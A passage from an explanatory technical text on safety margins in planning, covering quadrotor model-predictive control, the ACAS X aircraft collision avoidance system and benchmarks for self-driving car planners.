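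A single disturbance larger than the assumed bound will rarely cause a crash, because the tube allows for the largest push in the worst direction at every moment. Benders, Köhler and colleagues also calibrated the margins on more aggressive flights than their planner produced, which makes such failures less likely. But margins calibrated on recordings from calm days would be too small in a storm. The proof rules out collisions only if the bounds hold, and one successful simulated flight past an obstacle is weak evidence that they would hold outdoors.

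### Worst-case and probabilistic margins

Enlarging the bounds for safety can leave the quadrotor with no permissible plan. *Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2026) reports that, for a simulated quadrotor among obstacles, an earlier worst-case method could no longer find a plan when the quadrotor's parameters were uncertain by 6%. The study considered uncertainties of over 50%. Its own method, which adapts during the flight, needed about 14 milliseconds per plan.

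Designers can instead use a *chance constraint*, which limits the probability of a violation to a chosen level. If the error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a margin of 1.645σ is enough for 95% safety and 3.09σ is enough for 99.9%, so reducing the risk by a factor of 50 less than doubles the margin.

Suppose the disturbances near the wall are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 cm. About one in twenty then exceeds the earlier limit of 10 cm. With feedback that halves the error in each step, the standard deviation of the position error settles at 5/√(1 − 0.25), or about 5.8 cm. The margins are:

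| Assumption about the position error | 95% safe | 99.9% safe |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 9.5 cm | 17.8 cm |
| Any distribution with the same mean and standard deviation | 25 cm | 183 cm |

The worst-case margin was 20 cm. The second row uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often values from any distribution can exceed the mean by a given number of standard deviations. At 99.9%, the designer needs ten times as much room without assuming a normal distribution. That assumption matters most for rare, large errors, for which there is the least data.

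*Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (2026) looks for a compromise by guarding against all distributions whose mean and spread are close to the estimated ones. In its test, a simulated quadrotor must reach the point where a wall meets the floor while a steady wind blows it towards both surfaces. The average over the worst 20% of outcomes must stay within each limit. For a normal distribution, this requires a margin of 1.4σ, which still leaves an 8% chance of crossing the limit when the plan goes right up to the margin. Covering every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would require a margin of 2σ.

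The 17.8 cm margin also depends on the disturbances being independent, because independent gusts partly cancel out. If a steady wind makes every disturbance push the quadrotor 10 cm towards the wall, its error approaches 20 cm, which exceeds the margin that was supposed to be 99.9% safe. Engineers can measure the average wind and add it to the simulator, but any change in the wind during the flight will still cause errors.

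The risk also adds up over steps. Ten steps with a risk of 0.1% each allow a total risk of up to 1%. At ten steps per second, a one-minute flight has 600 steps and could have a total risk of up to 60%. To keep the total for the flight within 1%, the risk per step must be below about 0.0017%, which requires a margin of 4.15σ, or 24 cm. This is more than the worst-case margin, because a normal distribution has no largest possible disturbance. The true total is usually lower than these sums, since errors in neighbouring steps tend to occur together and the quadrotor is not always next to a wall.

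### Margins from recent prediction errors

*Conformal prediction* sets a margin without assuming that errors are normally distributed. It ranks past prediction errors by size and uses one of the largest as the margin. With 150 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, it uses the third largest. If the next error is equally likely to have any rank among all 151 errors, it will exceed the margin at most 2% of the time.

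Chee, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Robustification of Model-based Controllers using Conformal Prediction*, recalculate the margin throughout the run from the latest 150 errors, which they can weight differently because conditions may change. A long-horizon planner then produces a path that keeps this margin, and an ordinary controller follows it.

They first tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The cart was 50% heavier than the equations in the method's simulator assumed, and a neural network learned to correct some of the difference. The cart and pole stayed within their limits in all 30 runs. When the researchers instead put the limits directly into the controller, it failed to find a permissible plan at some point in five of 30 runs. With the tightened limits, this happened in 28 of 30.

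Much of the improvement probably comes from the longer horizon, since the separate planner looks 100 steps ahead and the controller looks only 25. The researchers also doubled the tightening by hand, so the runs do not show whether the conformal margin alone would have been enough.

Chee and colleagues then had a simulated quadrotor fly around a cylinder with a radius of 1 m. Its plotted path stays farther from the cylinder than those of the ordinary controllers, one of which came too close. The paper gives no collision rate over repeated flights.

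Their guarantee for the quadrotor doesn't limit the chance of failure, because it adds up the permitted failure rates over the horizon, and 50 steps at 2% make 100%. For a total of 1%, each step could have a failure rate of only 0.02%, and conformal prediction would need at least 4,999 past errors to set a margin for that rate. Collecting them at ten measurements per second would take more than eight minutes of flight, during which the wind may well change.

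The margin is also based on one-step errors and does not grow along the plan. Chee and colleagues say this makes permissible plans easier to find, and they rely on the controller to keep the quadrotor near the path. They leave analyzing how well it does this to future work.

Later research on such margins still relies on simulation. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) uses 100 simulated quadrotor runs to measure how often its method is safe. As with the delivery robot's rollouts, 100 runs are too few to show that the risk is very small.

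### Margins that depend on the manoeuvre

A fixed tube has to be wide enough for the most difficult manoeuvre, even when the vehicle is flying slowly. *Deep Learning Tubes for Tube MPC* (Fan, Agha-mohammadi and Theodorou, 2020) trains a neural network to predict how wide the tube must be along a particular plan. For a 90% tube, training penalises each unit of error beyond the tube's edge nine times as heavily as each unit of unused space inside it, so the total penalty is lowest when 90% of the errors fall inside.

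Fan and colleagues applied learned tubes to a simulated quadrotor and to a simpler system for which they could also calculate 95% bounds. The learned tubes were slightly narrower than the calculated bounds because, they explain, random training data rarely contain the worst sequences of disturbances, such as a long series of pushes in the same direction.

In *Dynamic Tube MPC*, Compton, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024) took a learned tube from simulation to a real hopping robot. They trained a network to predict the tube from the planned movements and the robot's recent errors, using 409,600 simulated runs of 20 seconds each, or about 95 days of hopping. Including more past errors made the tubes tighter, up to a point.

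They compared three planners on a simulated course with a narrow gap. All three used 90% tubes:

| Tube | Speed limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 m/s | Could not get through the gap |
| Fixed | 0.04 m/s | Reached the goal in about 40 seconds |
| Learned | 0.2 m/s | Reached the goal in about 20 seconds |

With the learned tube, the robot moved quickly in open space and slowed down in the gap, where it had to follow its path more closely. The real robot did the same while replanning ten times per second.

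A 90% tube would be a weak guarantee for a quadrotor near people, since the error may be outside the tube a tenth of the time. Leaving the tube causes a collision only if the quadrotor strays far enough toward an obstacle, but the 90% figure does not limit how far it strays.

Compton and colleagues think the main weakness is that their training runs used random commands, whereas the planner chooses its commands by optimisation. They shaped the random commands to resemble real plans, but the optimizer's curse applies here too, because a planner that searches for fast routes through narrow gaps will favour those for which the network predicts too narrow a tube. They suggest generating the training data with a planner, so that the network also learns from the kinds of plans it will be used on.

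## ACAS X: choosing aircraft manoeuvres from simulated encounters

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is at risk of coming too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on it in 2009 to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners worldwide must carry. ACAS X takes into account how likely each manoeuvre by a nearby aircraft is. A quadrotor can leave enough room for the worst gust its designers expect, but if airliners left enough room for the worst manoeuvre any nearby aircraft could make, pilots near busy airports would get far too many false warnings.

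ACAS X does nearly all of its lookahead before takeoff. Its developers compute a table of the expected penalty for each possible instruction in millions of situations, and in flight the system looks up the current situation once a second.

### Why a straight-line prediction is not enough

*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes how TCAS detects a threat. TCAS divides the distance to the other aircraft, the *intruder*, by the closing speed to estimate when the two will meet, and does a similar calculation for altitude. If the aircraft could soon be too close in both distance and altitude, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, such as an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more.

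Aircraft don't always continue in a straight line, so the developers of TCAS added many hand-written rules for exceptions. These rules are hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the latest revision took nearly six years, despite making only a few changes.

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory on the method behind ACAS X, compares that method with TCAS in a simulated encounter. TCAS advised a climb when its aircraft was 324 feet above a climbing intruder. Ten seconds later the gap had shrunk to 141 feet, and TCAS reversed the advisory to a descent. The intruder then levelled off and began to descend too, and the aircraft passed 94 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, the new method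 waited longer before advising a descent, then advised a faster one, and the aircraft passed 396 feet apart.

### The model and its costs

In the simplest version of the model, two aircraft approach head-on and neither turns. The state consists of five variables:

- the intruder's altitude relative to the equipped aircraft;
- the equipped aircraft's vertical speed;
- the intruder's vertical speed;
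- the time until they pass each other;
- the current advisory and how soon the pilot will respond to it.

The first advisory can be to climb or to descend at 1,500 feet per minute. The system can later cancel it, reverse it, or strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute. The simulated pilot responds to the first advisory after exactly five seconds and to later changes after three. At other times, both aircraft accelerate up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. To keep the calculation small, the model replaces this continuous range with five cases. Neither aircraft accelerates in the first case, which has probability 1/3. In the other four, which have probability 1/6 each, one aircraft accelerates either up or down.

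A *near mid-air collision* (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet (150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically of each other. The planner minimises the expected sum of these costs:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First advisory | 0.01 |
| Reversal | 0.01 |
| Strengthening | 0.009 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

The last entry is a small reward for ending an advisory once the danger is over. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos acknowledge that they chose the costs somewhat arbitrarily.

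### Computing the table backwards

*Dynamic programming* starts at the end of the encounter, where the cost is 1 for an NMAC and 0 otherwise, and works backwards one second at a time. With k seconds left, the lowest expected cost from state *s* is

J_k(s) = min over *a* of [C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · J_{k−1}(s′)],

where C(s, a) is the immediate cost of advisory *a*, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

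In a smaller example, the planner divides altitude into 100-foot bands, and an NMAC occurs if both aircraft are in the same band when they pass. In each step, the equipped aircraft's height above the intruder rises by one band with probability 1/4, stays the same with probability 1/2, or falls by one band with probability 1/4. A climb advisory adds one band per step. The planner applies a penalty of 0.01 when the system issues the advisory and no penalty after that.

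| Bands above the intruder | One step left: no advisory | One step left: climb | Two steps left: wait | Two steps left: climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.135 | 0.0725 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

With one step left and one band of separation, doing nothing has a 1/4 chance of an NMAC, so its cost is 0.25. A climb prevents the NMAC at a cost of 0.01. With two steps left and two bands of separation, the planner can wait and advise a climb only if the gap shrinks to one band. The chance of that is 1/4, so waiting costs 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025, compared with 0.01 for an immediate climb. With two steps left but only one band of separation, waiting costs 0.25 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.07, so the planner should advise a climb at once.

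The real table works the same way. Its grid has 8.7 million states, which combine 21 relative altitudes, 21 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 41 times and 23 advisory states. This is far fewer than in chess, and a single processor core computed the table in less than a minute. Dynamic programming can also calculate the probability of an NMAC from every state in eight seconds. Running random simulations for a minute from each state would take 17 years.

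### How the margin depends on probabilities and costs

This calculation has no fixed safety distance. In the example, the planner alerts when the aircraft are one band apart and waits when they are two bands apart, but this changes if pilots are slow to respond.

Suppose a pilot who has not yet responded starts to climb with probability 1/2 in each step. With two steps left and two bands of separation, waiting has an expected penalty of 0.034, because an advisory in the last step may come too late. An immediate advisory has an expected penalty of 0.026, so the planner needs a wider margin and should alert one band earlier. Raising the penalty for an alert from 0.01 to 0.03 makes waiting the better choice again and narrows the margin.

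The costs also determine how much risk the system tolerates. If no later advisory were possible, an alert would be worthwhile when it lowered the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point. But the system doesn't always issue an advisory when an NMAC is likely. In the first version of the real table, it issues no new advisory in the last five seconds, because the simulated pilot would respond too late for it to help. When the aircraft are still far apart but at nearly the same altitude, it also sometimes waits until it is clearer which of them will end up higher.

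### Using the table in flight

In real encounters the aircraft can turn, so the time until they meet is uncertain. Adding horizontal positions and speeds to the table would take over a terabyte of memory. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos avoid this by computing a second table, which gives the probability that the intruder will first come within 500 feet horizontally after one second, two seconds and so on. In flight, the system averages the costs in the first table, weighted by these probabilities. Together, the two tables need about 500 megabytes. The method assumes that the advisories affect only vertical motion.

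Sensor errors add further uncertainty. In the simulation, these errors have a standard deviation of 10° for the intruder's direction and 50 feet for its distance. Because the true state is uncertain, the system chooses the advisory *a* with the lowest Σ b(s) · J(s, a), where b(s) is the probability it currently assigns to state *s*.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the aircraft are on safe paths, in which case the penalty is 0 for waiting and 0.01 for descending. In the other 30% of cases, the penalty is 0.2 for waiting and 0.03 for descending. The average penalty is 0.06 for waiting and 0.016 for descending, so the system advises a descent, even though waiting would be better in the more likely case.

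This calculation assumes the system will know the exact state one second later, which can make waiting look slightly better than it is. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected this to have little effect, because the choice of advisory hardly changes what the sensors will reveal.

If one intruder is above the aircraft and another is below, descending away from the first could lead towards the second, so the system cannot simply avoid the closer one. A table covering both intruders would be at least a hundred times as large as a table for one, so the report proposes looking up the costs for each intruder separately and combining them.

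### Comparisons with TCAS

The *risk ratio* is the probability of an NMAC with a system divided by the probability without it. In simulations by Holland and her co-authors, the risk ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X. Both ratios include NMACs caused by the systems' own advisories, which make up more than half of the NMACs with ACAS X.

ACAS X also issued fewer alerts. The paper gives the reduction as 59% in its abstract and 50% in its text. Alerts that require a climb or descent fell by 28%. These figures come from replaying more than 100,000 recorded encounters around busy airports. If the recordings include only encounters in which TCAS issued an advisory, as the name of the monitoring programme suggests, the replay cannot measure how often ACAS X would alert when TCAS would not.

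More than 80% of TCAS alerts in the recordings occurred during normal operations, and about half involved aircraft deliberately flying 500 feet apart vertically. When two level aircraft approach head-on with this separation, TCAS always alerts and the tuned ACAS X does not.

Holland and colleagues needed nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months to get these results. The first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter, it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The developers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second reversal infinite. Penalties are therefore difficult to choose in practice, and a planner can follow them exactly while giving pilots useless instructions.

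Developers can see the trade-off between missed alerts and nuisance alerts by varying the penalty for alerting. With a penalty near zero, the system alerts in almost every encounter and prevents almost every NMAC. As the penalty rises, it issues fewer nuisance alerts but misses more of the dangerous encounters. In the 2011 tests, the new method could be at least as safe as TCAS with far fewer alerts.

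### When the model of the aircraft is wrong

These comparisons depend on simulated aircraft behaving like real ones. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos therefore computed a table with one model and tested it with others. They first varied the standard deviation of the random accelerations. A table designed for 8 feet per second squared remained safer than TCAS in tests with values from 0 to 15.

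They then took a table designed for head-on encounters and tested it with a more realistic model based on nine months of radar recordings. They also tried *robust dynamic programming*, which assesses each advisory with whichever of several models gives it the highest expected cost. Their three models had accelerations with standard deviations of 4, 6 and 8. The results were:

| System | Alert cost | NMACs per 100,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
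|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | n/a | 1,130 | 92.9% |
| Ordinary table | 0.01 | 88 | 93.2% |
| Robust table | 0.01 | 30 | 96.3% |
| Robust table | 0.1 | 290 | 83.1% |

The robust table prevented more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) but issued more alerts. With a higher penalty for alerts, it issued fewer alerts than TCAS and had about a quarter as many NMACs.

Sensor error had a larger effect. In a set of mostly head-on encounters, the new method's NMAC rate rose from 1 per million encounters with perfect sensors to 29 per million with realistic ones, while TCAS's rose from 61 to 75. The new method uses the intruder's measured direction to judge whether the intruder will pass at a safe distance, so an error in that measurement can make the method miss a real threat.

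The tests are good evidence that the method tolerates moderate errors in its model. But radar recordings contain few near-collisions, so even the realistic model has to simulate how most near-collisions would develop.

### Pilots who respond late

Radar recordings also show that pilots vary widely in how quickly and strongly they respond. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, simulated pilots who respond to a first advisory with probability 1/6 in each second. The average delay is still five seconds, but about 2.6% of these pilots have not responded after 20 seconds.

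The researchers compared one table designed for fixed delays with another designed for random ones. The figures are NMACs per million encounters:

| System | Pilots with fixed delays | Pilots with random delays | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table designed for fixed delays | 58 | 140 | 11.5% |
| Table designed for random delays | 59 | 72 | 12.9% |
| TCAS | 113 | 269 | 47.5% |

With the first table, random delays more than doubled the number of NMACs. The second table did almost as well with random delays as with fixed ones, but it produced slightly more alerts. Using the second table would be sensible even if most pilots responded on time.

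During an encounter, the system also tracks the aircraft's vertical speed and updates the probability that the pilot is following the advisory. If the aircraft does not start to descend after an advisory to do so, the system can account for this in its next advisory. The models do not include a pilot who deliberately does the opposite of the advisory, and a pilot who has decided to ignore it differs from one who might respond in any given second.

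### Two equipped aircraft

If both aircraft carry the system, each can make the other's job easier or harder. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared several ways to coordinate them. In one, each aircraft computes the best pair of advisories for both and follows its own half, without exchanging messages. In another, each aircraft plans as if the other had no system, but announces which direction the other must avoid. If the two choose the same direction, the aircraft with the higher identification number has to change. The table gives NMACs per million encounters:

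| Method | Perfect sensors | Realistic sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Joint plan, no messages | 7.7 | 165 |
| Separate plans, no messages | 7.0 | 30 |
| Separate plans, opposite directions required | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| TCAS | 12 | 14 |

Such small rates are hard to estimate from 500,000 simulated encounters, so the smaller differences may not mean much. But the joint plan clearly fails with realistic sensors. It assumes that both aircraft have the same estimate of their positions, but measurement errors can make each one's estimate place it above the other. In one simulated encounter, both received an advisory to descend and they passed 15 feet apart vertically. A simple rule that forces them to move in opposite directions prevents this, even though each aircraft's plan doesn't account for the other's advisories. The rule also works with existing equipment because TCAS already sends suitable messages.

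### What a formal proof can establish

Simulations can miss rare failures, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) used mathematical proof to look for them in ACAS X (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*). They worked with the development team on a version whose two tables had about 700,000 and 38 million grid points.

For each advisory, they derived a *safe region*, the set of positions and speeds from which following that advisory cannot lead to an NMAC. They proved the regions safe with KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about systems with both continuous motion and discrete decisions. They then compared the advisories in the table with the safe regions. The proof does not depend on the table, so developers can use the same regions to check later versions.

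The proof has several assumptions:

- The system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly.
- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and has no collision avoidance system.
- The equipped aircraft does not turn.
- The pilot starts to follow a first advisory within five seconds, with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity.

However, the pilot may accelerate up or down at up to a third of gravity before responding. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and the system advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot stays level for five seconds and then responds, the aircraft is 100 feet higher after about 10.6 seconds. If the pilot first accelerates downwards as hard as the model allows, reaching that height takes almost 30 seconds. An advisory issued 20 seconds before the aircraft meet would therefore fail the test, although it would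 give a pilot who behaved normally plenty of time.

Jeannin and colleagues found parts of the table that are provably safe and counterexamples in which following the table's advice could lead to an NMAC, and passed these on to the developers. A counterexample does not always mean a real danger, because the test rejects any advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it indefinitely, even if ACAS X would later strengthen or reverse it. In some situations, such as when two aircraft are already too close to manoeuvre, no advisory is safe.

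The proof also leaves out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground and for coordination with other aircraft. It provides strong evidence about ideal straight-line encounters, where simulations are least needed, but little evidence about turning aircraft or poor sensors, so both the proof and the simulations are necessary.

### Advisories near the ground

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided about 300 feet above the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. TCAS issues no resolution advisories below roughly 1,000 feet, so it could not have given the jet's pilots an instruction to climb.

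The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026), which investigated the accident, sent the FAA a letter on 17 February that recommended requiring ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry a collision avoidance system, and retrofitting existing ones. It also recommended a helicopter version, ACAS Xr, for all helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports, once the standard for it is published. These recommendations are not binding, and the equipment would become compulsory only if the FAA issued a rule or Congress passed a law.

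Replacing TCAS with ACAS X does not help at heights where both systems inhibit advisories. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate whether ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, could safely issue advisories at lower altitudes and, if so, to require the change on all aircraft that must carry a collision avoidance system.

A limit makes sense because an aircraft near the ground may have no room to descend, and its pilots are busy with landing or take-off. Aircraft near an airport often pass close to each other on purpose, so many alerts would be unnecessary. An unnecessary climb could lead to a conflict with a third aircraft, and frequent false alerts could make pilots less likely to follow a real one.

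But inhibiting alerts below a certain height still means accepting more missed alerts in exchange for fewer nuisance alerts. It has the same effect as an infinite penalty for alerting below that height, so the system issues no advisory even if a collision is almost certain and a climb would prevent it. With the penalties in the 2011 report, by contrast, an alert could be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of an NMAC by just over one percentage point.

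A penalty that depends on height would allow a more gradual change. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos suggest adding altitude above ground to the state and heavily penalising descent advice close to the ground. The system could then still advise a climb in a serious emergency. To set the penalties well, developers would need a realistic model of aircraft and helicopters near runways, including how often they safely pass close to each other.

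## Self-driving cars: planning among drivers who react

A street has too many possible combinations of vehicles, people, lanes and signals for a table like the one in ACAS X, so a self-driving car has to simulate its options while it drives, within about a tenth of a second. Other drivers respond to what the car does. Unlike poker opponents, most of them want to avoid a collision, so they will probably help to prevent one, but this is not guaranteed.

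Developers also use simulators to test new software before release, letting it drive through virtual streets and counting its mistakes. An inaccurate simulator can lead a company to put unsafe software into thousands of cars, while a wrong prediction made during driving affects one decision, which the car may be able to correct a moment later. Most of this section is about predictions made during driving.

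### How a car compares fifteen plans

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe PDM-Closed, a planner made entirely of hand-written rules. They tested it on nuPlan, a benchmark that turns 1,300 hours of recorded driving into simulated scenarios of 15 seconds each. The planner repeats this loop:

1. It finds the lanes that lead to its destination and takes their centre line as its path.
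2. It forecasts that every other road user will keep its present speed and direction.
3. It proposes fifteen plans, which combine five target speeds (20% to 100% of the speed limit) with three positions: on the centre line, or a metre to either side.
4. It simulates each plan for four seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, including how accurately the car's controller would follow it.
5. It scores the results for obeying traffic rules, making progress and keeping passengers comfortable.
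6. It chooses the plan with the highest score. If even this plan leads to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop instead.

The last step is a simple *safety filter*, which replaces a proposed action when it predicts the action could lead to harm.

Within each plan, the car sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule from 2000 for following the vehicle ahead:

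acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²].

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the target gap. The car's maximum acceleration is a, and δ sets how early the car eases off as it approaches v₀. On an empty road the acceleration falls to zero at v₀, and the car brakes whenever the gap is smaller than s*.

nuPlan scores range from 0 to 100, and a collision that is the car's fault usually reduces the score for that scenario to zero. Other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car by following IDM. On 1,118 scenarios known as Val14, PDM-Closed scored 93 with replayed traffic and 92 with reactive traffic. Plain IDM scored 76 and 77, and the best learned planner in the comparison scored 73 and 72. PDM-Closed took 91 milliseconds per plan. Without forecasts its reactive score fell to 86, so even the assumption that nobody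 changes speed was useful.

Dauner and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict where the human driver would go. It scored 86 for matching the recorded drivers, while PDM-Closed scored only 42. But when the network controlled the car, it scored only about 50, because its small errors accumulated until it left the road. Matching human drivers is evidently a poor test of whether a planner can drive.

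### What has succeeded PDM-Closed

Newer planners have raised the scores, mostly by combining learned proposals with rules. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, report the highest scores on Val14 in their comparison:

| Planner | Method | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.84 | 92.12 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.21 | 85.37 |
| FlowDrive* | Learned, with rules | 94.81 | 92.96 |
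| Mosaic | PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* combined | 95.56 | 94.18 |

Mosaic gets a plan from each planner at every step and rejects any plan that would cause a collision within two seconds. It scores the others by multiplying several numbers between 0 and 1, so a plan that leaves the road entirely gets 0 however fast it is. One of these numbers is a weighted average of scores for time to a possible collision (weight 7), progress (5) and comfort (2). Suppose two plans both score 1 for comfort. The faster one scores 1 for progress and 0.5 for time to collision, which gives (5 + 3.5 + 2)/14 = 0.75. The slower one scores 0.6 and 1, which gives 0.86, so Mosaic chooses it.

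Mosaic's collision check cut the number of collisions the car caused in the 1,118 scenarios from 40 to 16. Each planner had caused 25 with its original check, which worked only at low speed and braked at 4.05 m/s². Mosaic's check works at all speeds and brakes at 8 m/s². If a stationary obstacle is two seconds away, the stronger braking can stop a car in time from up to 32 m/s, while the weaker braking can do so only from up to about 16 m/s.

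Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 remaining collisions. They attribute ten to scenarios where no planner could have avoided a crash, such as those that start just before it, and two to nuPlan assigning fault to the wrong vehicle. The other four came from errors in perception and from forecasting that other vehicles would keep a constant speed and direction. The check has no allowance for such errors, so a plan passes even if another vehicle is forecast to miss the car by only a centimetre.

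Other planners have beaten PDM-Closed by the most on Test14-hard, a set of difficult scenarios. A rule-based planner in *RAD-LAD* (2026) scored 80.53 there with reactive traffic, 5.34 points more than PDM-Closed, mainly because it can change lanes and find a new route. Researchers chose these scenarios because PDM-Closed did badly in them, so the results exaggerate its weaknesses. Across six nuPlan settings, *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports an average of 85.62 for its diffusion-based planner and 84.49 for PDM-Closed, a small gain after three years of research.

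### How the simulated traffic affects the ranking

nuPlan's reactive traffic uses the same driver model, IDM, as PDM-Closed's proposals. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, acknowledges that this may give IDM-based planners an unfair advantage. Dauner and colleagues call the reactive vehicles unrealistically passive and the replayed ones too aggressive, since a replayed vehicle keeps driving even if the self-driving car is in its way.

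Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the IDM traffic with vehicles controlled by a diffusion model, a neural network that had learned from recorded driving. These vehicles change lanes, yield and steer around obstacles. The scores changed as follows:

| Driver | Ordinary scenarios, IDM traffic | Ordinary scenarios, learned traffic | Hard scenarios, IDM traffic | Hard scenarios, learned traffic |
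|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| Recorded human | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |

In the hard scenarios, the learned Diffusion-Planner now scored higher than PDM-Closed. The recorded human drivers scored low in IDM traffic, which suggests that it moves differently from the traffic they actually faced. They scored high in learned traffic, but this is weak evidence that it is realistic, because only the vehicles that interact most with the car use the learned model and all others repeat their recorded movements. The learned traffic may also favour Diffusion-Planner, because both are generated by diffusion models. A developer therefore has to find out which traffic is more realistic before deciding which planner is safer.

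nuPlan also gives planners the exact positions of all other road users. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested planners with imperfect perception in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images. He kept the perception part of UniAD, a learned driving system, and replaced its planner with sixteen textbook methods. Nine scored higher than the original planner, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. It hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner. It brought no improvement when another car steered towards it on purpose. In one such run UniAD's planner escaped by accelerating, while the slower textbook planner was hit.

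### The freezing robot problem

PDM-Closed assumes that nobody will react to it. A planner that makes this assumption may never move in a crowd. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the *freezing robot problem*. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

Safety margins can cause this. Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide needs to pass between two people who are 2 m apart, and the margin around each person grows by 0.3 m per second to cover the possible error in their predicted position. After three seconds the two margins cover 1.8 m of the gap, leaving only 0.2 m, so the planner rejects any plan that reaches the gap then. With more people, the margins can cover all the free space.

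More accurate predictions would help in this case, but not in a denser crowd. If the two people are 0.5 m apart, the robot doesn't fit between them even with no margin. A person would walk towards them and expect them to step aside. Trautman and Krause therefore argue that freezing has little to do with the quality of individual predictions or their uncertainty.

The remedy is to predict everyone's movements together, including how people will make room for the robot. A car merging into dense traffic needs this *interactive prediction* because a gap may open only after the car starts to move over. Its simulator must predict how the driver behind would respond to each plan the car considers.

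This is dangerous if the driver behind does not make room. Suppose recordings show that 95% of drivers let a merging car in. If the car relies on this, one merge in twenty depends on the other driver braking at the last moment. The car could instead edge towards the lane, watch for a second and continue only if the other driver slows down. If it mistakes 2% of unyielding drivers for yielding ones, the risk of merging in front of an unyielding driver falls to 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%. The car must still have room to turn back, much as the quadrotor's plan always had to end in a state where it could hover safely.

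The 95% figure is doubtful because people may treat a driverless car differently from the human drivers in the recordings, especially once they learn that it always gives way. Because of the optimizer's curse, the planner also tends to choose merges for which the simulator overestimates how much the other driver will cooperate.

### A following distance based on duties

A planner could instead rely on what other drivers are obliged to do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of rules developed at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. No car can guarantee that it will never be in a collision, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. RSS therefore aims to guarantee that the car never causes a collision,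 provided that other drivers behave within reasonable assumptions.

For a car that follows another, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if this is negative. The terms have the following meanings:

- v_r ρ is the distance the rear car covers at its present speed v_r during its response time ρ.
- ½ a ρ² is the extra distance if it accelerates at the highest permitted rate a during that time.
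- (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) is its braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached, if it brakes at b_r, the least braking it promises.
- v_f²/(2b_f) is the braking distance of the front car, which has speed v_f and brakes at b_f, the hardest braking the rule allows for.

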